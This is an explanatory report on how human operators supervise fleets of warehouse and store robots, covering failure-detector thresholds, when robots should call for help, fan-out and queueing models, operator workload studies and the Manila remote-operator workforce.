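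Engineers can choose a threshold by trial and error, or they can use conformal prediction, which calculates it from past runs and a chosen error rate. Suppose they have 99 successful runs and want no more than 5% of future successful runs to trigger a call. They note the highest failure score in each run, sort the 99 values from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the 95th.

If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. In general, for n runs and an allowed false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the value in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Both Xu and colleagues and *SAFE* vary the threshold during the task, because scores rise and fall even in normal runs.

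The calculation assumes that the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but it doesn't require the scores to follow any particular distribution. The exchangeability assumption fails when the work changes. Xu and colleagues set thresholds under normal conditions, then gave the robot a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, or a green towel when it had only seen white and grey ones. In some of these tests, the detectors flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but a warehouse whose packaging changes every season would have to keep collecting such runs.

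In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare the detector from *SAFE* for such changes by adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to its data. They measured F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over nine threshold settings. On a real arm running a policy called π0, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54. Calling a person on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With a related policy, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for calling every time.

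Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee in these systems limits only false alarms. A detector that scored at random would also meet the 5% limit but would miss about 95% of failures.

An earlier system, KnowNo, used conformal prediction to guarantee a chosen rate of task completion. A language model proposed options for the robot's next step, and if more than one remained after the calculation, the robot asked a person for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) reports that KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less human help than methods without a guarantee. The guarantee depended on the person always helping correctly, and it did not cover errors in vision or movement. For vision-language-action models (VLAs), which make long series of small decisions, *INSIGHT* reports that conformal prediction was useful mainly as a diagnostic baseline.

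### When a call is worth making

Let p be the probability that the robot will fail without help. A call is worth making if

p × cost of failure > cost of a call

Plus One Robotics puts the cost of a remote intervention at $2.50 and an on-site one at $50. If a call and an unaided failure cost these amounts, the robot should call whenever p, its probability of failing without help, is above 5%. At that threshold, calling is worth the cost even if as many as 19 out of 20 calls are unnecessary.

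In a hypothetical run of 1,000 picks, 20 would fail without help. The detector catches 90% of those failures and raises a false alarm on 3% of the other picks.

| | Would fail | Would succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot calls | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| Robot does not call | 2 | 951 | 953 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 47 calls (38%) are for real failures, and the detector misses two others. If the operator resolves every real failure called in, the calls cost about $118 and the two missed failures cost $100. Without a detector, the 20 failures would cost $1,000.

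The share of calls that are real falls as the robot improves. If only four picks in 1,000 would fail and the detector stays the same, the robot makes about 33 calls, of which 11% are real. An operator who finds nothing wrong nine times out of ten may start dismissing calls without checking them properly.

The rule also assumes that the operator can fix the problem. If help works only half the time, p has to be twice as high to justify a call. To account for this, Jiang and colleagues trained software on 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress the robot would make with and without an intervention. They also replayed 40 situations both ways, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more on average with an intervention. A call is also harder to justify when other robots are waiting for the same operator.

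The rule doesn't work when a failure could injure someone. An injury is so serious that even a tiny chance of one justifies a call, so a forklift working near people would call almost constantly. The operator's answer would often come too late anyway, since even a quick click takes about five seconds.

### Failures that trigger no call

The two unannounced failures in the table can do more harm than the 29 false alarms. A false alarm takes a few seconds of the operator's time. After an unannounced failure, the robot keeps working, perhaps swinging a badly held box over a walkway. An operator who waits for calls will probably be looking at another robot.

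A lower threshold catches some of these failures, but it cannot catch mistakes made with high confidence, because a robot that calls only when its confidence is low relies on the same model that made the mistake. If the vision software classifies a crouching worker as a stack of boxes with 99% confidence, any threshold that triggers a call would also trigger one for almost every real stack of boxes.

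Separate detectors can also miss certain kinds of failure. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 8 of 14 failures in a task with two cups, with one false alarm. It caught all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first, because those attempts stopped before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned.

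The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses different detectors for erratic and steady failures. The first detector uses statistics of the policy's planned movements, which keep changing when it fails erratically. In a steady failure, the movements are consistent but do not solve the task, so a separate vision-language model checks the camera images for progress.

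The robot can call a person if either detector raises an alarm, but according to the thesis, this may produce more false alarms. If two detectors each had the error rates in the example and made their mistakes independently, together they would miss 1% of failures instead of 10%, but false alarms would rise from 29 to about 58 per 1,000 picks. Two models that use the same dirty camera will not make independent mistakes, so a scale or barcode reader is often a better second check than another model that uses the same image.

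The robot can also call a person at certain steps regardless of how confident it is. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) lists required precision as one possible trigger, for example when a part has to fit into a narrow opening. The robot then doesn't have to detect its own mistake, but engineers have to know beforehand which steps are risky.

### Calls from the robot and interventions by the operator

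An operator who is watching may notice a failure that no detector reports. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested how well people do this. Their 27 participants were 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and five experienced operators. Each watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone watched the same recorded movements. After each intervention, the researchers ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot would cover.

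Novices intervened earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The robot covered more ground after help from intermediate or experienced participants than after help from novices or no help. Novices' help made no statistically significant difference compared with no help. Novices still rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced participants (6.8) and well above intermediate ones (4.2), though only 19 participants answered that question.

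One tunnel tested something close to a silent failure, in which the robot kept moving normally but turned into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, and on average the robot did better without human help. So a person watching a screen is a weak safeguard against mistakes that look like normal operation.

Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help. The paper describes this preference as stronger among novices, but its test found no significant effect of expertise. Only five operators were experienced, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four missions as independent observations, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

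In the follow-up study, Jiang and colleagues had twenty people, mostly novices, supervise a four-legged Spot robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions. In one session, participants had to rely on watching the robot, without alerts. In the other two, the robot called them based on either the fixed timeouts or the learned rule. Participants also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch it all the time.

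| | No alerts | Fixed timeouts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 52 | 44 | 39 |

The learned rule led to more exploration with fewer interruptions. Participants said alerts helped most when they were busy with the photographs, but more than a third of the learned alerts did not lead to a useful intervention. The logs could not be used to compare types of failure reliably, so the study cannot show whether people who receive alerts become worse at noticing failures that don't trigger an alert.

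## How many robots one person can supervise

An operator can usually help only one robot at a time. In the early 2000s, researchers at Brigham Young University developed a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. It calculates fan-out from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator must spend with a robot before leaving it alone again. Others have since extended the formula.

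### The fan-out formula

Suppose a robot works acceptably for a neglect time NT and then needs the operator for an interaction time IT. While it works alone, the operator has time for NT/IT sessions with other robots. Adding the first robot gives the fan-out:

FO = NT/IT + 1

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) derives the formula this way. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) gets the same result from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up, IT/(NT + IT). If each robot takes up a tenth of the operator's time, ten robots take up all of it.

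With a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 30 seconds, the fan-out is 600/30 + 1 = 21. Interventions take longer in remote driving, where Scholtz, Antonishek and Young measured an average of 161 seconds in 2003, according to Nickerson and Skiena's *Attention and Communication* (2005). With the same neglect time, the fan-out drops to 600/161 + 1, or about 4.7, so one operator could manage at most four vehicles.

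The formula also gives the neglect time a company needs for a given ratio of robots to operators. Third Wave's ten forklifts per operator would need a neglect time of at least nine times the interaction time, which is 4.5 minutes if a rescue takes 30 seconds and 24 minutes if it takes 161 seconds. False alarms shorten neglect time. If a robot that really needs help every 10 minutes also raises one false alarm in that time, its neglect time falls to about 5 minutes, and an operator who spends 30 seconds on each alert can manage 11 robots instead of 21.

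### Where the formula breaks down

The formula applies to identical robots that work independently. For a mixed fleet, Crandall and colleagues propose checking that, while each robot works alone, the operator has time to help all the others. A picking arm with a neglect time of two minutes and a yard truck that takes three minutes to rescue fail this test if they share an operator. The arm will sometimes have to wait for help, even if the truck rarely needs it.

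Neglect time also depends on the operator. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured it by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long they made progress without help. The results were too high because, in use, people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it to get around an obstacle.

Interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what to do and giving the command. They expect choosing and understanding to take longer as the fleet grows, and they think understanding probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots become. An interaction time measured with five robots may therefore underestimate the time needed with twenty.

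Sometimes there isn't enough work or space for more robots, which Olsen and Goodrich call task saturation. If ten forklifts already fill the aisles, an eleventh mostly gets in the way, even when the operator has time to supervise it.

A high fan-out can also mean less work done. In one test by Olsen and Wood, people steered simulated robots through a maze at different speeds. With one type of robot, they kept 4.44 robots moving on average at speed 3, but only 1.62 at speed 15. Yet the total ground covered, which is speed multiplied by the number of moving robots, rose from about 13 to 24 units. A company that slowed its robots down could likewise improve its ratio of robots to operators while getting less work done.

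### Random calls and the queue they form

One person can keep 21 robots going only if each robot stops just as the operator finishes with the previous one. In practice, robots stop at irregular times. Sometimes three stop together and two have to wait, and at other times the operator has nothing to do. The operator can't use that idle time to prevent later waits, because a robot can't be helped before it stops.

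The machine-repair model, which engineers originally used for mechanics looking after factory machines, calculates the effect. Each of N robots is working, waiting or getting help. This is a finite-source queue, meaning that calls come from a fixed number of robots and a waiting robot cannot call again. The standard version treats working times and interaction times as random, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). With r = IT/NT, the operator is idle for a share of time

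P₀ = 1 / Σ [N!/(N − k)!] rᵏ, summed from k = 0 to N

The operator's load, or the share of time spent helping, is 1 − P₀. Each robot goes through a cycle of working, waiting and getting help. The operator completes (1 − P₀)/IT rescues per second, so a full cycle takes N × IT/(1 − P₀) seconds. Subtracting the working and helping time leaves the average wait:

W = N × IT/(1 − P₀) − NT − IT

For a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 30 seconds, this gives:

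| | 10 robots | 15 robots | 20 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator load | 46% | 67% | 84% |
| Calls that find the operator busy | 42% | 63% | 81% |
| Average wait | 19 s | 42 s | 83 s |
| Robots working, on average | 9.2 | 13.4 | 16.8 |

Going from 15 to 20 robots doubles the average wait and adds only 3.4 working robots. With 21 robots, the number the fan-out formula allows, about 17 are working at any moment instead of 20.

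*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators' performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit allows 15 robots in this example, since a sixteenth would raise the load to 71%. With interactions of 161 seconds, it allows three vehicles. A fourth would raise the load to 72% and the average wait to over two minutes.

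These waits are estimates. They would be shorter if every rescue took exactly 30 seconds, and longer if the operator needed extra time to switch between robots. The model covers only lost output.

NASA researchers found a similar pattern for air taxis. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, timed remote pilots' radio calls in an earlier flight simulation, then simulated one pilot handling the calls for 4 to 12 aircraft. A call took about 14 seconds. When the number of aircraft tripled, the pilot's load rose from 28% to 80%, while the calculated average wait rose almost tenfold, from 5.8 to 56 seconds. The wait formula assumes more variation in call length than the recordings showed, so the true waits were probably shorter, perhaps by almost half.

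Cummings and Mitchell deal with waiting by adding a wait time WT to the fan-out formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Wait time includes time spent in a queue for the operator's attention and delays when the operator hasn't noticed a problem. In simulations of military drones, including wait time cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%, mostly because of unnoticed problems. The number fell by 36% even when the drones were automated enough that the operator handled only exceptions.

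The extended formula probably underestimates how many robots one operator can supervise when robots queue for help. With the 42-second wait from the table, it gives about nine robots, although the operator in that example supervises 15 and is busy only 67% of the time. A robot's wait in the queue does not use up the operator's time, because the operator is helping another robot meanwhile. Automatic calls keep many problems from going unnoticed, but a robot that fails without calling could wait for minutes, whatever the operator's load.

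### Sharing operators between sites

Operators can shorten the waits without extra staff by sharing their robots. If three operators each have 15 robots of their own, a robot may wait for its operator while the other two are free. Letting all three serve all 45 robots prevents this and cuts the average wait in the machine-repair model from 42 seconds to 13. Each operator's load rises from 67% to 70%, because robots that wait less work more and so call for help more often. The gain will be smaller if operators have to help at sites they do not know well.

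Sharing also helps with long rescues. Nickerson and Skiena point out that if one person looks after four cars and each intervention takes 161 seconds, the last car in line goes unwatched for more than eight minutes. They suggest that one supervisor watch many vehicles and pass each rescue to a free operator, so the supervisor can keep watching the rest.

The model assumes that robots stop independently of one another, but a failed Wi-Fi access point, a faulty software update or a new kind of shiny packaging can stop many at once. If 15 robots stop together and each rescue takes 30 seconds, a single operator reaches the last one after seven minutes, and the average wait is three and a half minutes. Three operators sharing 45 robots would reach the last of those 15 after two minutes, as long as the other 30 kept working. If all 45 stopped, the last would again wait seven minutes.

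Nickerson and Skiena note that call centres have the same problem, because a local emergency makes many people in the area ring at once. Some centres pass the extra calls to a centre in another time zone, which is less likely to be busy. This suggests sharing robot operators between sites that handle different goods and update their software on different days.

Nickerson and Skiena's simulations of vehicles that needed a remote driver for 30% of their route show a milder form of the problem. The fan-out formula predicted 3.3 vehicles per operator. The actual figure was 2.8 when the vehicles took different routes and 2.3 when they all took the same one, measured by how much faster the whole group arrived than if the vehicles had gone one at a time.

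### Can one person watch 50 store robots?

According to press reports on Telexistence's shelf-stocking robots, each operator in Manila watches about 50 of them, and the robots need help 4% of the time. Whether one person can supervise that many depends on what the 4% measures.

If the 4% is a share of operating time, an average of two of the 50 robots need a person at any moment. One operator can help only one of them at a time, so the fan-out is 1/0.04 = 25 robots per operator, and even two operators would have no time to spare. The claim could still be true if the 4% includes time that robots spend waiting for an operator. In the queueing model, one person could then support all 50 robots while being busy just under 70% of the time, but the help itself would have to take only about 1.4% of each robot's time.

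The 4% may instead be a share of items, meaning that the robot needs help with one drink in 25. The operator's load is then

50 robots × items per robot per hour × 0.04 × seconds per rescue ÷ 3,600

If each robot places 1,000 drinks in 24 hours, or about 42 an hour, the 50 robots need 83 rescues an hour, one every 43 seconds.

| Time per rescue | Operator load |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 12% |
| 30 s | 69% |
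| 60 s | 139% |
| 161 s | 373% |

An operator who only had to click on an image could easily manage 50 robots at this rate. It probably takes longer than 43 seconds to put on a headset and pick up a dropped can, and if so, one person could not handle every rescue that way. The load would be higher after deliveries, when many shops restock at once.

Staffing suggests a ratio lower than 50 robots per operator. If the 60 or so people in the Manila office each work 40 hours a week, it takes 4.2 people to staff one desk around the clock, so about 14 are on duty at a time. With one robot in each of about 300 stores, each operator would supervise roughly 21. Fifty may be the number assigned to an operator at quiet times, or the number shown on one screen. It is believable as an all-day average only if the 4% refers to items and most rescues take less than half a minute.

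### Which robot to help first

When several robots are waiting, software can show them to the operator in a fixed rotation, let the operator choose, or rank them. Rotation takes no effort but doesn't account for urgency, while choosing takes longer the more robots there are. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a ranking can be worse than rotation if it uses the wrong measure. For example, a ranking by lack of progress would keep putting a robot with a broken wheel first, even though the operator can do nothing for it.

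If every waiting robot needs a person's help, a good simple method is to rank them by the cost per minute of delay divided by the time the rescue takes, highest first. This is Smith's rule, from a 1956 paper on scheduling. Suppose a stopped arm costs $2 a minute and needs 10 seconds of help, while a forklift blocking an aisle costs $6 a minute and needs 60 seconds. Helping the forklift first costs $8.33 in total, including the delay during each rescue. Helping the arm first costs $7.33, because the forklift waits only 10 seconds longer.

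Choosing which robot to help is harder if robots can recover, or get into worse trouble, while the operator is busy elsewhere. Mathematicians call this a restless bandit problem, in which limited attention must be divided among processes that keep changing even when ignored. A common approach is to calculate a Whittle index for each robot, which is roughly the benefit of helping it now instead of leaving it alone. The operator then helps the robot with the highest index. Each index depends on only one robot, so the calculation stays manageable for a large fleet. According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), Dahiya and others worked out in 2022 when this method can be applied to robots that share an operator.

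Wang, Liu and Wang study AI software agents that share one person's help. Each agent can ask the person for missing information, search for it itself, or work on other parts of its task. They prove that no ranking calculated separately for each agent is always optimal, because the best question to answer first depends on all the others waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its plans cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible plan, and 18 to 31% less than those produced by three common rules for when to ask.

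That gain may not carry over to warehouses. The model assumes that the person's answers are always right and that the software is given the true probability that a search will succeed. It also compares rules for when to ask for help, but a stopped arm often can't continue without it. If the agents can neither search nor do other work, answering the most urgent question first is optimal again, since every answer in the model takes the same time. A picking arm that can set a difficult parcel aside and move on to the next is closer to the agents in the paper.

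Operators can also plan their help in advance. In *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, Cai, Dahiya and colleagues consider robots that can finish every task alone but work faster when someone teleoperates them. They schedule the operator's help so that all the robots finish their work as early as possible. An exact solver took 8.3 seconds to plan for two robots with eight tasks each, and 296 seconds for three robots with 15 each, so the researchers developed a faster approximate method. It first speeds up whichever robot would finish last. If that robot has to wait for the operator, the method tries speeding up the robot ahead of it to free the operator sooner. Scheduling requires knowing how long every task will take, which is more realistic on a repetitive production line than when handling mixed parcels.

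In manufacturing, one way to avoid the queue is to time the robots' movements so that they do not need help at the same moment. Idiap's *Making skilled manufacturing workers more effective through the supervision of multiple robots* describes a study of this approach that Michael Hagenow and colleagues published in 2023. One person supervises two sanding robots and can correct one at a time while it moves. The robots learn the task from human demonstrations. Corrections are likely in parts of the movement where the demonstrations differ, so software adjusts each robot's speed to let only one reach such a part at a time. In a preliminary study, this shortened the scheduled sanding time, but Idiap does not say by how much. The approach suits planned movements better than warehouse faults, which are harder to predict.

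### Experiments with one person and several robots

Early simulation studies found that one person could control 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, according to Cummings and Mitchell. Much of this range comes from differences in the robots' abilities and surroundings, as Olsen and Wood showed by varying both in tests with eight people each. Each participant used 18 simulated robots to search a maze for ten targets. The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, the next type bounced off and tried again, and the most capable planned a way around. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving usefully.

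| Robot type | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a way round | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Clearing obstacles from the maze nearly doubled the fan-out of the most capable robots but had little effect on that of the other two types. A smaller display that made people scroll reduced the fan-out of the planning robots from 5.11 to 3.97 in a maze with 35% obstacles.

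Crandall and colleagues tested whether measurements of individual robots can predict how a team of robots will perform. They had 13 people use simulated robots to explore and find goals, and used the results to predict how long a team of three robots would take. Then 24 other people each managed such a team. The predictions were close in simple surroundings, but in complex ones, teams with less autonomous robots finished much sooner than predicted because people parked robots in different areas and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. Single-robot tests therefore predict team performance less reliably when robots can take over one another's work, as they often can in a warehouse.

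A person teleoperating one robot has little capacity to control a second. In *Web-based Experiment on Human Performance in Dual-Robot Teleoperation*, people who had to push a box with two simulated robots found it hard to control both. An operator supervising a fleet has the same limit while driving one of its robots.

A workload can be too high even when a model shows time to spare. Saephan and Sadler took their radio calls from a flight simulation with twelve licensed pilots. With 12 aircraft, the pilots rated their workload close to the top of the scale, although the later queueing model estimated that they were free a fifth of the time. Mistakes such as using the wrong call sign were common even with four aircraft, when the model estimated their load at only 28%. Each trial lasted 30 minutes, which is too short to show how people would cope over a full shift.

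## What the work demands of the operator

An operator can have too much to do, like the pilots in NASA's simulation, or too little, sometimes within the same shift. Several robots may need help at once, or a forklift may block an aisle while the operator looks for a camera that shows its forks. At other times every robot works normally for hours, and the operator only has to watch. Operators in Manila spend a small part of their shift correcting robots by hand, according to Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*. But when a can falls, the operator has to work out what happened in a back room about 3,000 km away.

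### Measuring workload

The most common measure of workload is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare the six scales in pairs to give each one a weight. Many researchers skip this step and average the raw ratings.

A single rating at the end of a session doesn't show how the load varied. If an operator's load is 10 out of 100 for 55 minutes and 100 for five, the average is 17.5, which looks like an easy hour. People also use the scales differently, so a score of 40 from one person may mean the same as 55 from another. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing each person's scores only with that person's other scores.

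A secondary task measures the operator's workload during the work. The operator might have to press a button whenever a light comes on, and slow presses suggest that the robots are taking up most of their attention. But the extra task adds to the workload, and it reveals little about boredom, because an operator who has stopped paying attention to the robots may press the button very quickly.

Heart measurements don't require a response from the operator. Mental effort tends to raise the heart rate and make the beats more regular, but so does physical effort, which is a problem when someone controls a robot by moving their arms. *Inferring Operator Emotions from a Motion-Controlled Robotic Arm* (2025) used an electrocardiogram and concluded that it was unsuitable for this kind of work because the operators' movements disturbed the signal.

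Pupils also widen with effort, but they do so when the screen gets darker too. An eye tracker can record many times a second where someone is looking, but it doesn't show why they looked there or whether they understood what they saw.

### Watching when little happens

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. An operator looking for a rare fault on a wall of camera feeds has a similar job, although the feeds are more varied than a dial.

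*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) studied what makes an operator look from one robot to another. Its 12 participants, recruited on a university campus, each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots doing household tasks or searching a hallway, with three camera views per robot. Afterwards the participants replayed and explained some of their gaze shifts, and a language model suggested patterns and further explanations.

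The researchers calculated an attraction score for each robot activity by dividing its share of the gaze shifts towards a robot by its share of the time. If a robot spends 10% of the time gripping things and 20% of the shifts occur during gripping, gripping scores 2. Fine movements of the arm and gripper scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1. Some participants realised that they habitually looked away when a scene became predictable. One was bored when a robot got stuck and paid attention again only when the robot seemed to find a new object.

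This is a problem for supervision because a robot that has stopped is often the one that needs help. It also supports using automatic alerts, since a timer can detect a stationary robot without relying on the operator's attention.

Zhou and colleagues want designers to adapt robots and screens to each operator's habits, but their results give only weak support for doing this person by person. Participants' agreement on which actions drew their attention was 0.24, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Among people who watched the same type of scene, it was much higher, at 0.54 to 0.70. The scene may therefore matter more than the person, although the study can't separate the two because each participant saw a different pairing of videos.

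The study also could not measure lapses of attention, because the researchers asked participants to keep their focus by talking to the robots throughout. Talking might help operators stay attentive, but the study had no silent group for comparison.

### Interruptions from the robots and from colleagues

*On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* (Dahiya, Cai and colleagues, University of Waterloo, 2023) tested what happens when another job interrupts the operator. The 39 participants were students and personal contacts with no experience of monitoring robots. About half watched recorded video from four mobile robots, and the rest watched nine. They had to report any robot that stopped, drove in circles or turned from side to side without moving forward.

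Each participant did this in three two-minute sessions. One session had no interruptions. In another, participants regularly had to leave the monitoring screen to answer questions about a possibly faulty robot, which the paper calls an intrinsic interruption because it is part of the main task. In the third, they had to retype a message to a colleague, an extrinsic interruption. Each interruption came after 15 to 40 seconds of monitoring.

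Neither kind had a statistically significant effect on the share of faults people reported or how fast they reported them. The number of robots clearly affected both. With four robots, most people found more than 70% of the faults, and with nine they found fewer.

Interruptions made the work feel harder. Across all participants, NASA-TLX workload scores rose significantly with the fault questions and rose further with the messages. In the nine-robot group alone, the increase from the fault questions was not significant. Participants rated returning to the robots an average of 3.2 points harder on a 20-point scale after typing a message than after answering a fault question.

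Interruptions may still harm performance. If a fault began while someone was typing, the researchers started timing only when that person returned to the monitoring screen. A person who types 200 characters a minute needs about 25 seconds for the longest message, and a robot blocking an aisle would block it for that whole time. The test also lasted only two minutes. The robots in the videos were faulty about 30% of the time, and each fault lasted 30 seconds on average, so four robots would have produced only about five faults. Missing one lowered the score by 20 percentage points, which makes moderate effects hard to detect.

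Frequent faults also make this a test of busy operators. Someone who sees a fault every half minute has little chance to drift off.

### Understanding the scene after a call

Situation awareness means knowing what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. An operator who opens a call can quickly see what is there, for example that a can is on the floor and the arm has stopped. But the live picture does not show that the gripper has already dropped three cans, or that someone left the room a few seconds ago and may come back.

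Dahiya and colleagues suggest that interruptions may have had little effect on the Waterloo participants because they could recognise every fault from the robot's current or very recent behaviour, without knowing what it had done earlier. The simulated tunnel search by Jiang and colleagues was harder because only someone who remembered the robot's route could see its mistake. An operator returning to such a search from another task would presumably do worse than the participants in that study, who watched one robot without interruption, but neither experiment tested this.

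Little of the evidence comes from people who do the job. The tunnel study included a few experienced operators, and the NASA pilots were professionals, but most other participants were newcomers.

| Study | Participants | What they supervised | Length of a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahiya and colleagues | 39 students and personal contacts | Four or nine robots on recorded video | 2 minutes of monitoring |
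| Zhou and colleagues | 12 newcomers from a campus | Two robots on recorded video | 8 minutes |
| Jiang and colleagues (2026) | 20, mostly novices | One real robot outdoors | 10 minutes |
| Saephan and Sadler | 12 licensed pilots | 4 to 12 simulated aircraft | 30 minutes |

The longest of these sessions lasted 30 minutes, far less than an eight-hour shift. The experiments are therefore better evidence about overload, which can build up within minutes, than about boredom and fatigue.

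### Why better robots can make the rare rescue harder

An operator supervising 15 robots that each work for 10 minutes between 30-second rescues would handle about 80 calls an hour under the machine-repair model, or about 640 in an eight-hour shift. If one call in 1,000 is for a load slipping off a forklift, the operator would see that fault about once every two shifts.

If every kind of fault becomes ten times rarer, the operator gets about 72 calls a shift and sees a slipping load once in 14 shifts, or nearly three working weeks. The operator then has less practice, and long experience of robots that were fine whenever they were checked. Each robot needs help about once every 100 minutes instead of every 11, so the operator also knows less about what it was doing before the call.

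Software usually improves fastest on common faults, which leaves the unusual ones to people. The Straits Times' *Japan’s FamilyMart to introduce AI-powered drink restocking robots* describes machines, due in shops from January 2027, that can put fallen bottles back by themselves. If the Manila operators no longer had to handle simple falls, they would lose their easiest practice but still have to deal with harder cases, such as a bottle that had rolled under a shelf. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories in 1983, noting that people left with the difficult cases need more skill than before but get less practice.

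Giving the operator 150 of the improved robots would bring the number of calls back to roughly its old level and keep the operator in practice. But each robot would still call only once in 100 minutes, so the operator wouldn't regain familiarity with individual robots.

Better robots do not necessarily lead to more accidents overall, even if operators miss a larger share of the remaining failures. An operator who misses 10% of 1,000 failures misses 100. If the number of failures falls to 100 and the miss rate doubles, the operator misses 20. After a tenfold reduction in failures, the number missed can rise only if the miss rate rises more than tenfold, which is impossible for anyone who was already missing 10%. Many of the Waterloo participants were missing more than that. Better robots could still lead to more accidents if operators start out missing very few failures, if the remaining failures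 are much more dangerous than the ones the software has eliminated, or if a company removes other protection because its robots have a good record.

### What might help

Alerts have the best experimental support. In the outdoor test by Jiang and colleagues, the learned rule cut reported workload by a quarter. Alerts help with both kinds of load because people can do something else and still notice a call. However, people who rely on alerts may look at the robots less.

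Better camera control also helps. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) compared interfaces for steering a remote robot through a headset. The interface with the lowest workload let people turn the camera by moving their heads, and its NASA-TLX score was 18% below that of the interface with the highest workload. Those two interfaces also differed in how people drove the robot, so the camera doesn't account for the whole gap. Head control of the camera also brought higher ratings for usability and the feeling of being there.

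A replay of the last few seconds could show an operator what led to a call. Attune offers a replay that starts five seconds before a gaze shift and ends half a second after it. Participants said it helped them recover the context, though one participant could not tell whether it had restored a memory or created a false one. However, they were explaining where they had looked and did not have to rescue anything. A 5.5-second replay would more than double the time for a five-second click but add only 18% to a 30-second rescue. It makes most sense for long, confusing calls, and only after the robot has stopped, because a vehicle moving at 2 m/s would cover 11 m during the replay.

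Dahiya and colleagues suggest holding unrelated messages until a monitoring task ends, and assigning the watching and the fixing of robots to different people. Nickerson and Skiena proposed the same division for remote driving. The Waterloo experiment gave a reason to try both ideas but did not test either.

Older evidence supports rotation. Mackworth's volunteers did not show the usual decline when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. EU machinery law also directs manufacturers to avoid monitoring that needs long concentration. In a control room, though, each incoming operator has to relearn the state of the robots. A two-minute handover every half hour would take up about 7% of the time.

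Training makes operators much better at controlling an arm. Mint's *Workers in China are teaching robots everyday chores*, citing Reuters, reports that beginners using headsets and controllers sometimes need 300 attempts to produce one usable movement, while experienced trainers may need 50. Experience also helped in the tunnel simulation.

Operators need deliberate practice at handling rare faults because they seldom see them in ordinary work. A company could show them recorded or simulated faults among the live feeds, much as airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into scans of real bags. At eight inserted faults a shift, an operator would see 160 in 20 shifts. If they caught 90%, the company would know their detection rate to within about five percentage points. The company would have to make sure that operators did not miss a real fault while responding to an inserted one.

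### Pay and shifts in Manila

Most accounts of the Manila office are based on one Rest of World article from October 2025, so finding the same numbers in several outlets doesn't further confirm them. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*, for example, repeats the article's 4% figure and its interview with Juan Paolo Villonco, founder of Astro Robotics, which employs the operators.

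The monthly pay that Slashdot reports for the Manila operators works out to between $1.56 and $1.97 an hour, assuming a 160-hour month. SoraNews24 (2022) reported a job advertisement offering robot pilots in Japan at least 1,450 yen an hour. That is 232,000 yen for 160 hours, or about $1,550 at 150 yen to the dollar, so the Manila operators earn between a sixth and a fifth as much. Holistic News puts the average Japanese minimum wage at nearly $2,400 a month, which is very unlikely to be right if an employer could advertise a job at much less.

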